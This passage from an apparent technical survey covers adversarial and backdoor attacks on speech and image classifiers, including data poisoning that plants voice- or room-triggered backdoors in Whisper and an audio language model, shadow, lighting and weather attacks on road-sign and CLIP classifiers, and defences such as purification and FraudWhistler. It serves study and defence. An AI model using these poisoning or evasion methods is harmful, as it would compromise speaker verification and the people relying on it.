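Reverberation should be irrelevant to which word someone said, so developers often add the acoustics of many rooms to the training data to teach a model to ignore them. TrojanRoom hides its altered recordings in this routine step. Its high success rates show that a classifier can learn to recognise a room when tampering has made the room useful for predicting the label, but they are not evidence that ordinary classifiers do so.

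Other models also keep information that their task does not require. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) found that a simple classifier could identify a chosen speaker with about 98% accuracy from the internal signals of Whisper, which only has to transcribe the words. They used this to make a person's own voice the trigger. One tampered version of Whisper transcribed 90% of the target's recordings as a fixed phrase, but only 1.7% of other speakers' recordings. The victim activates the backdoor by talking, so the attacker does not have to be present.

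Some properties of a sound make better triggers than others. In *Hidden in the Noise*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) tampered with 5% of the training data for language models that accept audio. Changing the speed or emotion of speech activated the backdoor every time on their main test, while changing the volume worked only about 5% of the time. Background noise worked 89% of the time, but software that keeps only the speech cut this to about 1%, while the speed trigger still worked 83% of the time. A trigger that changes the speech itself, as reverberation does, is harder to remove than a separate sound.

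An artificial filter can replace the room as the trigger. In *GDBack*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) convolved speech with a filter that delays some frequencies without changing their strength. With their settings, sound near 4,000 Hz arrives about 12 milliseconds later than low-pitched sound. After they had altered 5% of the training recordings, the filter made speaker-identification models name the target speaker 97% of the time on average.

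The models learned this filter precisely. Moving the delay from 4,000 to 3,500 Hz reduced success against one model from 98.7% to 0.9%. The trigger still worked in a real room. When the researchers played altered speech from a phone to a computer a metre away, the attack succeeded 96.5%, 99.0% and 78.0% of the time against three models. Fixed filters give the same result in any order, so the speech still carries the trigger after the room adds its own reverberation. Unlike TrojanRoom, this attack does not depend on a particular room, but the attacker needs a loudspeaker, which a liveness check might detect.

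### Access to the training

TrojanRoom's strongest assumption is that the attacker can alter the training data. Chen and colleagues suggest that the attacker might publish a speech dataset or work for the company that builds the system. The attacker also has to know which room the system will be used in, so an insider or a supplier targeting a specific victim is more plausible than a stranger who uploads recordings for anyone to use.

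The attack needs a lot of altered data. To work well, it required altering about 6% of the training set for command recognition and 5% for speaker recognition, or roughly 1,850 and 455 recordings in the smaller tasks. Koffas and Conti's ultrasonic trigger needed less than 1%.

The altered recordings are hard to detect by ear. After hearing examples, 30 volunteers flagged only 22% of the reverberant recordings, compared with 50% to 87% for four other triggers. But the volunteers judged only the sound, not the labels. Anyone who checks the labels would easily notice a recording of "bed" labeled "yes". If 6% of the labels are wrong, a random sample of 50 recordings will contain at least one mislabeled recording about 95% of the time. Wrong speaker labels are harder to spot, because the inspector would have to know the voices. An insider could also make the changes automatically during training,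 when nobody is likely to listen.

An attacker can plant a backdoor without using the victim's training data by publishing a tampered model for others to build on, as in Yun and colleagues' siren attack. Their backdoor damaged performance on all nine tasks for which they adapted the model, although extensive retraining of the whole model could weaken the backdoor.

Retraining may also remove a backdoor by accident. When Krčo and colleagues retrained their tampered Whisper on clean speech, the backdoor almost disappeared, even when the new data did not include the target speaker. The backdoor was more persistent in Qwen2.5-Omni, a language model that accepts audio, where one round of retraining reduced the attack's average success rate only from 46% to 32%. Chen and colleagues' backdoor survived retraining in smaller models, so a developer who retrains a downloaded model cannot assume that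 this has made it safe.

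## Shadows, weather and viewing angle as attacks on image classifiers

Shadows, fog and changes in camera angle can also mislead image classifiers, even when people still recognise the object. For example, an attacker who controls where a shadow falls on a road sign may cause a classifier to misidentify it.

These attacks share a mathematical form with reverberation. A transformation T turns the image x into T(x, p), where p is a list of numbers such as an angle or the corners of a shadow. The attacker looks for the p that gives

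max L(f(T(x, p)), y), with p in P

Here f is the classifier, y is the correct label, and the loss L is large when the output is far from y. To make the classifier output a chosen wrong label t, the attacker minimises L(f(T(x, p)), t) instead. P is the set of allowed parameter values, such as angles up to 30 degrees, and keeps the result natural without limiting how much each pixel changes. For reverberation, T(x, r) = x * r, and the parameters are the samples of the impulse response r or the dimensions of a room that would produce it.

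### Turning and shifting a picture

An early study used only three parameters. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, rotated each picture by an angle θ and shifted it by δu and δv pixels. A point at (u, v), measured from the centre, moves to

u′ = u cos θ − v sin θ + δu
v′ = u sin θ + v cos θ + δv

They allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of about 10% of the picture's size. Five horizontal shifts, five vertical shifts and 31 angles make 775 combinations, which is few enough to try them all. The table gives the accuracy of ordinary networks of the time on CIFAR-10 (tiny pictures in ten classes) and ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes).

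| Attack | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One random rotation and shift | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Worst of ten random ones | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| 200 steps along the gradient | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst of all 775 | 2.8% | 31.4% |

Following the gradient did no better than a single random guess. The researchers plotted the loss against angle and shift and found many low peaks, where a search that only climbs gets stuck. Ten random guesses worked much better. If a share q of the combinations of angle and shift fools the classifier, the chance that at least one of k random guesses works is 1 − (1 − q)^k. For ten guesses, this chance is 89% when q is 20% and 10% when q is 1%.

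Rotation can push the corners of a picture out of the frame, so Engstrom and colleagues repeated the test with a black border that kept everything in view. Accuracy on ImageNet still fell from 73.6% to 15.4%, so missing content does not explain the errors.

Walking around an object is more complex than rotating a flat picture, because it changes the side the camera sees. *Not all Views are Created Equal* (2024) examined nine more recent vision models for unstable viewpoints. It separates uncommon views, such as a cushion from an odd angle, from accidental ones, such as a painting seen at such a steep angle that its content disappears. Only the uncommon views could count as adversarial examples, because people cannot recognise objects from accidental views either.

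### A shadow on a road sign

An attacker can cast a shadow without touching the target. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Shadows can be Dangerous*, used triangular shadows, which have six parameters, the coordinates of three corners. They converted each image to a colour space that separates lightness from colour, and changed only the lightness:

new lightness = k × old lightness inside the triangle, and unchanged outside it

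In 400 photographs, real shadows reduced lightness to 0.43 of its value on average and barely changed the colour, so the researchers set k to 0.43.

A particle swarm search places the triangle. A group of candidate triangles moves around the sign, each drawn towards the best position it has found and the best the group has found. The best position is the one that gives the classifier the least confidence in the correct label. The search needs these confidence scores but no gradients. Estimated gradients had proved unreliable, partly because each pixel is either inside the triangle or outside it.

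The attack fooled a classifier of US signs 98.23% of the time and a classifier of German signs 90.47% of the time. Successful attacks took an average of 91 queries on the US classifier and 127 on the German one. With a fainter shadow (k = 0.70), the success rates fell to 73% and 67%. The paper gives no success rate for randomly placed shadows, so it is unclear how much the search contributed.

To attack real signs, Zhong and colleagues averaged the objective over random changes in brightness, perspective, blur and shadow depth, much as audio attackers average over rooms. Outdoors, they used cardboard to cast the shadow on a US "speed limit 25" sign and filmed the sign as they approached it. The classifier mislabelled all 220 frames, nearly 96% of them as "speed limit 35". In a dark stairwell lit by a flashlight, it mislabelled 95% to 100% of the frames for four signs. The researchers drew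 a box around the sign by hand in every frame of the outdoor test, so they did not test a complete driving system.

Complete systems may be harder to fool than classifiers alone. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested published physical attacks on commercial systems. Some worked every time against particular functions, but the overall success rate was much lower than expected. One likely reason is that commercial systems commonly store detected signs by location, so an attack that causes misreadings in only some frames may not fool them.

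### Light attacks on newer models

More recent experiments target CLIP, a family of models that match images to text. CLIP classifies a photograph by picking the closest match from a list of written labels. In *When Lighting Deceives*, Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) relit whole scenes using several imaginary lamps. Each lamp has two parameters for position, one for brightness and one for spread. The lamps' brightness patterns add up, and a generative image model redraws the photograph under the new light. A gradient-free search adjusts the lamps.

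*Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses one triangle of coloured light with nine parameters: two for its position, one for its size, three for its colour and three for the angles that set its corners. A genetic algorithm keeps the best of 50 candidates, combines and mutates them, and repeats this for up to 200 generations. An attacker can produce the resulting triangle with a flashlight, a coloured plastic sheet and a cut-out template.

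Zhao and colleagues compared these attacks with the older shadow attack on 300 photographs. The table gives the accuracy of four CLIP models.

| Attack | OpenCLIP | Meta-CLIP | EVA-CLIP | OpenAI CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 98% | 98% | 93% |
| Shadow | 84% | 82% | 95% | 79% |
| Relit scene | 46% | 64% | 84% | 51% |
| Coloured triangle | 29% | 23% | 36% | 11% |

The shadow attack was much less effective here than on road signs. The pictures and labels changed along with the models, so this doesn't show that newer models resist shadows better. Zhong and colleagues designed the attack for close-ups, in which a triangular shadow can cover much of the object.

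The coloured triangle did the most damage, although it covers at most about 5% of a square picture. Its corners lie on a circle whose radius is at most 20% of the picture's shorter side. EVA-CLIP lost only 3 points to the shadow but 62 to the coloured triangle, so resistance to one lighting attack does not reliably predict resistance to another. These figures come from digitally altered photographs, and real lamps and cameras would allow a narrower range of colours.

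### Ordinary and optimised weather

Simulated weather can cause errors without any optimisation. *fakeWeather* (2022) describes fixed patterns of rain, snow and hail on a camera lens, designed knowing only the classifier's image size. On CIFAR-10, they fooled small networks 30% to 82.5% of the time. *AdvRain* (2023) used random search to place 20 raindrops on the lens, which reduced one ImageNet classifier's accuracy by more than 45%.

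*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2019) gives the clearest comparison of random and optimised effects. The researchers later expanded its benchmark to 19 attacks. The snow attack adjusts the brightness of individual flakes, and the fog attack adjusts the numbers from which a graphics algorithm draws the fog. The main score is a classifier's average accuracy under eight attacks, including snow, warping and blocky pixels. ResNet-50, an older standard network, was 76.1% accurate on unaltered photographs. Its average accuracy fell to 55.2% when the effects were random and 1.6% when the researchers optimised them.

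People did far better than the classifiers, correctly naming the object in 91.2% of the attacked pictures and 95.4% of the unaltered ones in a multiple-choice test. Optimised snow or fog can therefore meet the full definition of an adversarial example, although the image may look artificial to people even when they can still label it.

Researchers have continued to optimise weather against newer targets. *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) tests optimised fog on eight classifiers of aerial and satellite images, with unoptimised fog as a comparison. *A Semantic Decoupling-Based Two-Stage Rainy-Day Attack for Revealing Weather Robustness Deficiencies* (2026) optimises rain to attack vision-language models.

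### Three parameters or thousands

The number of parameters affects which kind of search works. The table compares the image attacks with three ways of altering sound.

| Alteration | What the attacker chooses | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Tube | Length and diameter | 2 |
| Rotation and shift | Angle and two distances | 3 |
| Shadow | Three corners | 6 |
| Coloured triangle | Position, size, colour and angles | 9 |
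| Simulated box-shaped room | Dimensions, positions and T60 | 10 |
| AdvReverb filter of 0.1 seconds | Every sample, at 16,000 a second | 1,600 per segment |

An attacker can try every rotation on a coarse grid, but not every impulse response, because an impulse response has too many parameters. Trying five values for each parameter takes 125 attempts with three parameters, 15,625 with six and about two million with nine. If each of the 1,600 samples in the AdvReverb filter is a parameter, the number of attempts has more than 1,100 digits.

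Random guessing was also much less effective with Kaufmann and colleagues' attacks, most of which have many parameters. After 1,000 random attempts per image, average accuracy was still 74.1%, while gradient search reduced it to 7.2%. Engstrom and colleagues had found the opposite, that random guessing worked better than gradient search. The number of parameters probably explains much of the difference, but the attacks also differ in how smoothly the loss changes.

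Attackers who can't see inside the model can search a larger space if they use feedback from earlier attempts. The search for a coloured triangle tests at most 10,000 candidates, far fewer than two million, because each generation of candidates builds on the last. The black-box version of AdvReverb also used feedback but sometimes needed tens of thousands of queries.

An attacker who can make only a few hundred queries would therefore do better to search over room dimensions, or over the two dimensions of a tube, than over individual samples, but would have less control over the output. Zhong and colleagues could not use shadows to produce a chosen wrong label, and suspected that shadows can change an image in too few ways. A tube can likewise imitate only some voices, whereas AdvReverb, with full access to the model, nearly always reached its chosen target.

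### Does resistance to one alteration carry over?

The usual defence is adversarial training, in which developers optimise attacks against the model during training and train it to give the correct label anyway. Most such training uses added pixel noise under an L∞ or L2 limit. Kaufmann and colleagues tested whether this training also protects against attacks that were not used in it. All figures in the table are accuracies.

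| Model | Unaltered | L∞ noise | Snow | Average of eight attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50, trained on L∞ noise | 54.5% | 38.9% | 15.6% | 10.0% |
| ResNet-50, trained on L2 noise | 56.1% | 34.1% | 15.4% | 13.9% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large | 87.3% | 0.0% | 4.0% | 19.2% |
| DINOv2 ViT-large | 86.1% | 15.3% | 14.2% | 27.7% |

Noise training helped a little against the other attacks but lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by at least 20 points. It also lowered accuracy under random versions of the eight effects, from 55.2% to 43.2% or lower. A test with ordinary weather could therefore rank two models in the opposite order from a test with optimised weather.

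Two larger models did better on average without adversarial training. DINOv2, which learned from a very large collection of unlabelled images, had the highest score, 27.7%. But a stronger set of noise attacks reduced its accuracy under L∞ noise from 15.3% to zero, so that score may partly reflect weak attacks.

Training against noise did not protect classifiers from rotation either. Engstrom and colleagues found that a noise-trained CIFAR-10 model kept 6.0% accuracy under the worst rotation and shift, compared with 2.8% for an ordinary model. On handwritten digits, noise training reduced accuracy under this kind of attack from 26.0% to 1.2%.

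Training on the right alteration works better, but the results depend on how developers choose the training examples. Adding random rotations and shifts to the training data raised worst-case accuracy on ImageNet only from 31.4% to 32.9%, while training on the worst of ten random ones raised it to 52.8%. Random shadows helped more: after training with them, the success rate of Zhong and colleagues' attack fell from 98% to 59% for US signs and from 90% to 74% for German signs, and the attack needed several times as many queries. *Shadows Aren't So Dangerous After All* (2022) instead proposes giving the classifier an extra black-and-white map of the sign, computed with a brightness threshold that adapts to each part of the image.

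Newer work finds similar gaps. In *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025), CLIP models trained against L∞ noise resisted it but remained vulnerable to L2 noise and adversarial patches. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) found in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* that adversarial training generalises poorly to unseen attacks. For example, training against L2 noise gives poor protection against an attack that warps the image. Retraining the model on the new attack can then weaken its resistance to the old one.

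Dai and colleagues also offer a partial explanation. They proved that the difference between a model's losses under two attacks is at most

M × (average largest shift under attack A + average largest shift under attack B) + D

where a shift is the distance that an attack moves the model's raw output scores, M depends on the loss function, and D shrinks as the number of test images grows. Penalising these shifts during training improved worst-case accuracy across three attacks by 5.48%. But a developer can directly reduce only the shift under a known attack. The shift under an unknown one may remain large, so the bound does not guarantee protection.

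Training on several attacks at once does not reliably make a classifier robust to other attacks. An earlier version of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* reports that training on both L∞ and L2 noise took twice the computation of training on L2 noise alone and raised the score for other attacks only from 50.7 to 50.9. A later method that learns which noise to train on raised average accuracy under the eight attacks on CIFAR-10 from 39.8% to 51.1%.

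None of these experiments involved sound, but they suggest that a speech model trained on added noise may not resist reverberation designed to fool it. Similarly, in the *DeePen* tests of fake-speech detectors, training on other effects gave little protection against echo.

### Where reverberation differs

A shadow changes only part of a picture, so a defender could classify several overlapping crops and compare the answers. A triangular shadow that covers 5% of the picture will miss many of the crops. Reverberation leaves almost no clean part to compare, because only the first few milliseconds of a recording, before the first reflection arrives, match the dry sound.

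Shadows also act on each pixel separately, whereas reverberation mixes sound from different moments. A defender who knows where a shadow lies and how dark it is can restore the picture, apart from noise and rounding, by dividing the lightness there by 0.43. Undoing reverberation requires an estimate of the whole impulse response, and any frequency that the echoes have nearly cancelled may still be lost in noise.

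Fog and relighting are closer to reverberation because they can affect a whole scene, but blur is the closest visual equivalent. A uniform blur is a convolution, like reverberation, but it can spread each point over its neighbours in every direction, whereas a room spreads each moment of sound only over later ones. The blur attack in Kaufmann and colleagues' collection varies its strength across the picture, similar to how AdvReverb changes its filter from one phoneme to the next.

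## Defences that train on many rooms, clean the signal or check the room

Researchers who design an attack also choose which defences to test it against. Defences from other groups provide a more independent test, although they were mostly designed to counter added noise. Some groups train a detector on many rooms or clean the recording before it reaches the classifier. Others look for signs that a sound has passed through two rooms or that the classifier's answer is unstable.

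### Training for rooms the detector has not met

An attacker can choose a room after the defender has finished training, so a fair test uses room impulse responses that were not in the training data. A detector trained repeatedly on the same few responses can learn their peaks and dips, and this may have happened with the detectors that did worse on unseen tubes. The retraining on ReplayDF did not test for this problem, because it used responses from the same 109 set-ups as the test recordings.

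Luong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RADAR Challenge 2026*, describe a fake-speech detection competition that changed the room impulse responses between its two phases. For each clip, real or fake, the organisers randomly selected which alterations to apply from a chain that included silence trimming, background music, compression and reverberation.

| | Development | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Clips | 44,034 | 102,726 |
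| Language | English | English, Mandarin, Japanese and Vietnamese, with two regional varieties |
| Speech generators | 6 | 10 |
| Chance of added reverberation | 25% | 20% |
| Source of responses | Traer and McDermott's survey | Recordings from Aachen, image-source simulations and synthetic responses |

The winning team had an equal error rate (EER) of 4.63% in development and 5.10% in evaluation. The leader of the first phase finished second, and its EER rose from 1.27% to 5.67%. Another team moved from tenth place to third, with EERs of 16.03% and 8.04%. All three detected much better under mixed conditions than the organisers' baseline, a public wav2vec 2.0 and AASIST detector trained on ASVspoof 2019, which had EERs of 37.71% and 42.6%.

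The results are less informative about rooms, because languages, generators and most other alterations changed along with the room responses, and Luong and colleagues have not yet broken the scores down by alteration. Only about a fifth of the evaluation clips had added reverberation. If the winning detector made no errors on the rest, its overall error rate of 5.10% could mean a rate of about 25% on the reverberant clips.

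Some of the responses may not have been new to the detectors either. Teams could train on any public data that did not overlap with the development set, and the Aachen responses are public. The synthetic responses come from Luong's 2024 study and derive from the same survey as the development set. A stricter test would use responses that the organisers had measured themselves and kept private.

### Drowning the attack in noise

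Purification alters every recording before classification, in the hope of destroying whatever an attacker has added. Recent versions use a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into realistic data step by step. The defender first mixes the recording x with random noise ε,

x_t = √a_t · x + √(1 − a_t) · ε

where a_t falls from 1 towards 0 as the number of steps t grows. The network then removes the noise, one step at a time. If all goes well, the noise drowns the perturbation and the network rebuilds ordinary speech without it.

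Bai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification*, tested whether diffusion purification protects a model by adding noise or by removing it. They attacked the speaker-verification model ECAPA-TDNN with added noise, then compared AudioPure, an existing diffusion purifier, with a version that skips the denoising. They also trained a network to predict helpful noise for each recording. The table gives EERs with one step of noise.

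| Treatment | Ordinary speech | Attacked speech |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25% | 69.35% |
| Noise, then denoising (AudioPure) | 2.90% | 3.85% |
| Noise only | 2.80% | 4.05% |
| Learned noise | 1.75% | 4.45% |

Denoising hardly mattered here, but it seemed to matter more when the attacker knew the defence and optimised through it. The EER on attacked speech then rose to 10.40% for AudioPure and 41.60% for plain random noise, although the two had distorted the speech about equally. The learned noise, which uses no denoiser, reached 11.15%. Denoising may really protect against such an attacker, or it may just make the gradients harder to follow.

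These results are consistent with *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition*, a 2022 paper that found that defences which only transform the input became ineffective against adaptive attacks. It also found that combining a transformation with adversarial training gave accuracy 13.62% higher than adversarial training alone.

Purifying fake speech carries an extra risk, because the process may remove the synthesiser's traces along with the attack. Kayhan and Yan (2026), in *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, try to avoid this by purifying strongly only when a recording looks suspicious:

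1. Purify the recording v lightly to get v′.
2. Compute the gap s(v) − s(v′), where s is the detector's score for "real".
3. If the gap is larger than a threshold set on ordinary recordings, purify v strongly and classify the result. Otherwise, classify v unchanged.

An attack that depends on faint noise should lose much of its score in the first step. For the AASIST detector, the EER under one attack fell from 61.92% to 4.25%, while the EER on ordinary speech rose only from 1.17% to 1.83%. Purifying every recording at one fixed strength gave EERs of 9.17% under attack and 4.11% on ordinary speech. The method helped a third detector, Res-TSSDNet, less, and its EER under attack stayed between 15% and 22%.

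An adaptive attacker kept about two thirds of the altered clips below the threshold, so they escaped strong purification. AASIST's EER was 25.00% under this attack, compared with 64.17% with no defence. Simply rounding the samples to fewer levels did better in that test, with an EER of 16.67%. The purifier is also slow. On a powerful graphics processor, it took 8 to 15 seconds to process an average ordinary recording and 31 to 52 seconds to process an attacked one.

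Both studies tested only added perturbations. A rough calculation suggests that noise would stop some reverberation attacks and fail against others. In Bai and colleagues' test, the attack was about 35 decibels below the speech and the plain noise about 12 decibels below, so the noise had roughly 170 times the attack's energy. AdvReverb's difference from ordinary reverberation was 18.7 to 30.3 decibels below the speech, so the same noise would be stronger than that difference too. Parveez's detector caught the basic AdvReverb attack by adding noise.

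A plastic tube is harder to defend against. It can strengthen one component of a voice by 7 decibels relative to another, and noise 12 decibels below the speech would leave most of that change intact. The denoiser would probably leave it too, because a hollow voice still resembles speech.

### Estimating the dry signal

Dereverberation attempts to recover the speech as it left the speaker's mouth. With a known response, this can be simple. In the two-sample example, the microphone received (1, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2), and the echo repeats the dry sound at 40% strength two samples later. The defender can subtract the echo as it arrives:

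x[n] = y[n] − 0.4 x[n − 2]

This returns (1, 0.5, 0, 0), the original sound. If the defender estimates the echo at 30% instead, the result is (1, 0.5, 0.1, 0.05, −0.03, −0.015, …). A quarter of the echo remains, and a faint new one follows it.

Defenders normally have only the recording and must estimate the echoes from it. A standard method, weighted prediction error, works on each frequency band separately. It predicts the late reverberation in a frame from earlier frames and subtracts the prediction:

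X̂(t, f) = Y(t, f) − Σ_τ G(τ, f) Y(t − τ, f), with τ ≥ D

The method estimates the weights G from the recording. The delay of D frames keeps it from subtracting the speech along with the echoes, but also leaves the early reflections in place. ClearMask's filters end within 30 milliseconds, so the method would probably miss most of their effect. AdvReverb poses a different problem because its filter changes from phoneme to phoneme, while the usual form of the method fits one set of weights to a whole recording.

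No published study appears to have tested dereverberation against AdvReverb or a tube. The nearest evidence is on speech enhancement, which aims to make recordings clearer in general. *Measuring the Robustness of Audio Deepfake Detection under Real-World Corruption* (Li, Chen and Wei, 2025) tested ten fake-speech detectors on clips altered in 18 ways. Adding an echo delayed by 0.1 seconds lowered the accuracy of one detector, based on wav2vec 2.0, from 98.7% to 55.8%, but hardly affected an automatic estimate of sound quality, which stayed above 4 out of 5.

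Li and colleagues then cleaned the altered clips with a commercial tool, Adobe Podcast Enhance. Detection improved most for clips with added noise or MP3 compression, and only modestly for those with other alterations, including echo. Echo optimised for an attack might be harder to clean up than the ordinary echo they used.

Enhancement can also remove the faint marks that a speech generator leaves in its output. *Source Verification for Speech Deepfakes* (2025) studies how to use these marks to trace a fake to its generator. Enhancement did more damage than any other processing tested, including added noise and MP3 compression, and raised the EER by more than 25% on average. Detecting fake speech may be less sensitive to enhancement than tracing its source, but both tasks can depend on such marks.

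One test did apply cleaning to an optimised reverberation. *ClearMask* protects recordings from voice cloning, so here the fraudster cleans the signal. *ClearMask* tested its protection against WaveGuard, a set of simple transformations meant to destroy added noise: rounding the samples to 8 bits, reducing the sampling rate to 8,000 a second, filtering, and rebuilding the sound from a coarse spectrogram. None recovered the voice well enough for a clone to pass speaker verification. As in ClearMask's other removal test, this may be partly due to the changes it makes to the sound besides reverberation.

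### One room or two

A defender can also examine the sound's acoustics without altering it. Live speech has passed through one room response, and replayed speech has passed through two. Gaubitch and Looney looked for a property that separates them without requiring knowledge of either room.

They chose the spectral standard deviation, which measures how much a response's strength varies between frequencies:

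σ = √[ (1/N) Σₖ (H(k) − H̄)² ]

H(k) is the strength at frequency k in decibels, and H̄ is its average. Far from the source, many reflections reach the microphone at effectively random times, and their sum has nearly the same statistics in every room. In theory, σ is about 5.6 decibels for a single room, whatever its size or reverberation time.

When sound passes through two rooms in succession, their gains at each frequency multiply, so their decibel values add. If the peaks of one room are unrelated to those of the other, the variances add too, and σ rises to √2 × 5.56, or about 7.9 decibels. The paper gives a theoretical value of 8.28, but the values for the pairs of responses that Gaubitch and Looney examined clustered close to 8.

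The microphone has to be far enough from the source for reflections to dominate. Closer in, the direct sound evens out the peaks and dips, and σ falls. Most of EchoFake's microphones were that close to the loudspeaker, so this method would probably work poorly on its recordings.

A defender receives only the speech, not the room's response, so Gaubitch and Looney trained a small neural network to estimate σ from half-second pieces of reverberant speech. Its average error was 0.29 decibels in simulated rooms it had not been trained on. They then used the estimate alone to detect replays in two ASVspoof datasets, without training on either.

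| Dataset and conditions | EER |
|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019 (simulated rooms), all | 22.37% |
| Large rooms, short reverberation, close microphone | 33.43% |
| Small reverberant rooms, distant microphone | 2.24% |
| The same, with a distant first recording and a poor loudspeaker | 1.04% |
| ASVspoof 2021 (real rooms), all | 36.28% |
| Largest distances | 16.39% |

For comparison, the best official baselines had EERs of 11.04% in 2019 and 38.07% in 2021. The 2019 baseline had trained on data much like the test data, so the method did fairly well for one that uses a single measure of room acoustics. But an error rate of 36% in real rooms is far too high for the method to work alone. Gaubitch and Looney did not test an attacker who adapts deliberately, but their results for short distances show that an attacker can raise the error rate by recording the victim from close up or holding the loudspeaker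 near the microphone.

The method has a larger gap with synthetic speech. A cloned voice usually has no reverberation when it is generated. If a fraudster plays it through a loudspeaker, it picks up the reverberation of one room, just as live speech does. The method therefore works better against replays of real recordings than against replays of fakes.

The tube and a room together have a σ between that of one room and that of two. If each round trip in the tube keeps half the amplitude, the formula for the tube's response gives a σ of about 3.2 decibels, which combines with the room's 5.6 to make about 6.4. A real tube reflects high frequencies less, so the combined σ would probably be lower and easy to confuse with that of an ordinary room.

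### Does the answer waver?

*FraudWhistler* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) protects speaker recognition. Like the random-room detector, it exploits the fact that small changes to a recording disrupt an attack built from faint noise more than they disrupt genuine speech.

The system alters copies of each recording in six ways: rounding the samples, compressing the file, adding noise, adding reverberation, deleting short pieces and deleting bands of frequencies. It runs every copy through the speaker model and records how much the similarity score differs from the original's. A simple classifier, trained only on recordings without attacks, then flags any recording whose scores change unusually. Because training uses no attacks, the method is not tied to one attack algorithm.

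FraudWhistler stopped 98.7% of attacks on average across five algorithms, including attacks that failed to fool the speaker model. The detector flagged 86% to 94% of attacks, depending on the task. When the researchers played attacks through a loudspeaker in a room of 6 by 7 metres, the system stopped at least 96% at every distance and with every phone they tried. This result is partly due to the room, since many more attacks failed to fool the speaker model as distance or background noise increased.

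An adaptive attacker can optimise the perturbation to survive all six alterations. These attacks succeeded about 75% of the time once their noise was within 15 decibels of the speech. Wang and colleagues argue that people would notice noise that loud, and asked 31 volunteers to pick out altered clips. At the noise level most favourable to the attacker, the volunteers and FraudWhistler were each 84% accurate.

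That worst case assumes that a person is listening and that the attack sounds wrong. The second assumption is weaker for reverberation, because AdvReverb's listeners were much closer to guessing whether audio had been attacked. An attacker could therefore make large changes before anyone noticed.

Wang and colleagues tested only added perturbations, so it remains open whether the identification would waver for someone speaking through a tube. It would probably waver less than with added noise, because the tube changes broad regions of the spectrum and no small piece of the waveform is essential to the result. Fixed filters can also act in any order, so adding a test room's reverberation to speech from a tube gives the same sound as speaking through the tube in that room. The filter attack by O'Reilly and colleagues, optimised over simulated rooms, kept working in a real one.

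However, a tube attacker needs only to pass the threshold, and may do so by a small margin. An honest user's voice usually matches its own profile closely, so the same alteration could make the system reject the attacker but still accept the user. The tube filter and the real tube also often gave different results, which suggests that some impersonations depend on fine details. Running FraudWhistler on Mystique's live recordings would show whether this defence works, as long as the test also included honest people in echoing rooms, whose scores may fluctuate too.

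This method is less likely to catch fake speech with added reverberation. If the detector errs because reverberation masks the synthesiser's traces, a second room's reverberation will mask them further, and the score may stay firmly on "real".

Reverberation is also a less reliable alteration to test with than white noise. In a preliminary experiment, adding reverberation lowered the similarity scores of attacks by 0.47 more than those of genuine speech, on a scale from −1 to 1. This difference fell to 0.27 once the attacker had adapted. With white noise, it fell only from 0.68 to 0.59.

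### What the defences cost honest users

| Defence | Ordinary speech, without → with defence | Result against an adaptive attacker | Tested on reverberation or other filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training (RADAR teams) | Not reported | Not tested | Yes, unoptimised |
| Learned noise | EER 1.25% → 1.75% | EER 11.15% | No |
| Selective purification (AASIST) | EER 1.17% → 1.83% | EER 25.00% | No |
| Two-room check | Not reported separately | Not tested | Yes, unoptimised |
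| FraudWhistler (verification) | Accuracy 99.67% → 94.33% | About 75% of attacks succeed, with audible noise | No |

Small increases in the rejection rate add up over many calls. Among 1,000 honest callers, the learned noise would cause about five more rejections if the operator set the threshold at the EER. FraudWhistler would cause about 53 more. If one call in 1,000 is an attack, FraudWhistler would reject about 57 honest callers for each attack attempted. A bank could ask those callers for a password, but a smart speaker that wrongly rejected one in every 18 of its owner's requests would soon annoy people.

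The last two columns show that few defences have been tested against reverberation optimised to defeat them. The adaptive attacks used only added noise, and the reverberation tests used only rooms that nobody had optimised against the defence. The main exception is the random-room detector, which an adaptive version of AdvReverb largely evaded.

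## Whether an effect found on one classifier carries over to others

An attacker who cannot query a system depends on transfer from another model. Defenders face a related problem, because a weakness that researchers found in one detector may not exist in theirs. Papers often call a result general, but the word can refer to five different claims:

- A recording altered to fool one model also fools a second model.
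- One filter works on new speech, from speakers or sentences the attacker did not use to design it.
- One method works on a new task, after the attacker has optimised it again.
- Reverberation from ordinary rooms, which nobody has optimised, raises the error rates of many models.
- A simulated result holds in real playback, when the sound travels through an actual room.

Chen and colleagues optimised AdvReverb separately for each model, and even their black-box version queries the model it attacks. Their success on three tasks shows that the method adapts well, but not that any of their altered recordings would fool a second model.

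| Case | Claim it tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *ClearMask*, reverberation only | Second model | 88.4% protection against a cloning system not used in optimisation |
| LiveMask, reverberation only | New speech | 89.4% protection against the same system |
| AdvReverb | New task | At least 95% targeted success on each of three tasks |
| Luong and colleagues | Ordinary rooms | Higher error rates for three detectors out of three |
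| ReplayDF | Real playback | Higher error rates for six detectors out of six |
| Mystique | Real playback | 61.6% of predicted impersonations worked live |
| Proteus | None of the five | One detector, tested with files |

The evidence on new speech is weaker than it appears in the table, because LiveMask does not report whether the test sentences were separate from the 150 seconds of speech used to design the filter. A tube is also a fixed filter that has to work on whatever the attacker says, but each tube suits only one attacker's voice. Xue and colleagues' Echo results would support several of the claims if the success rates were known.

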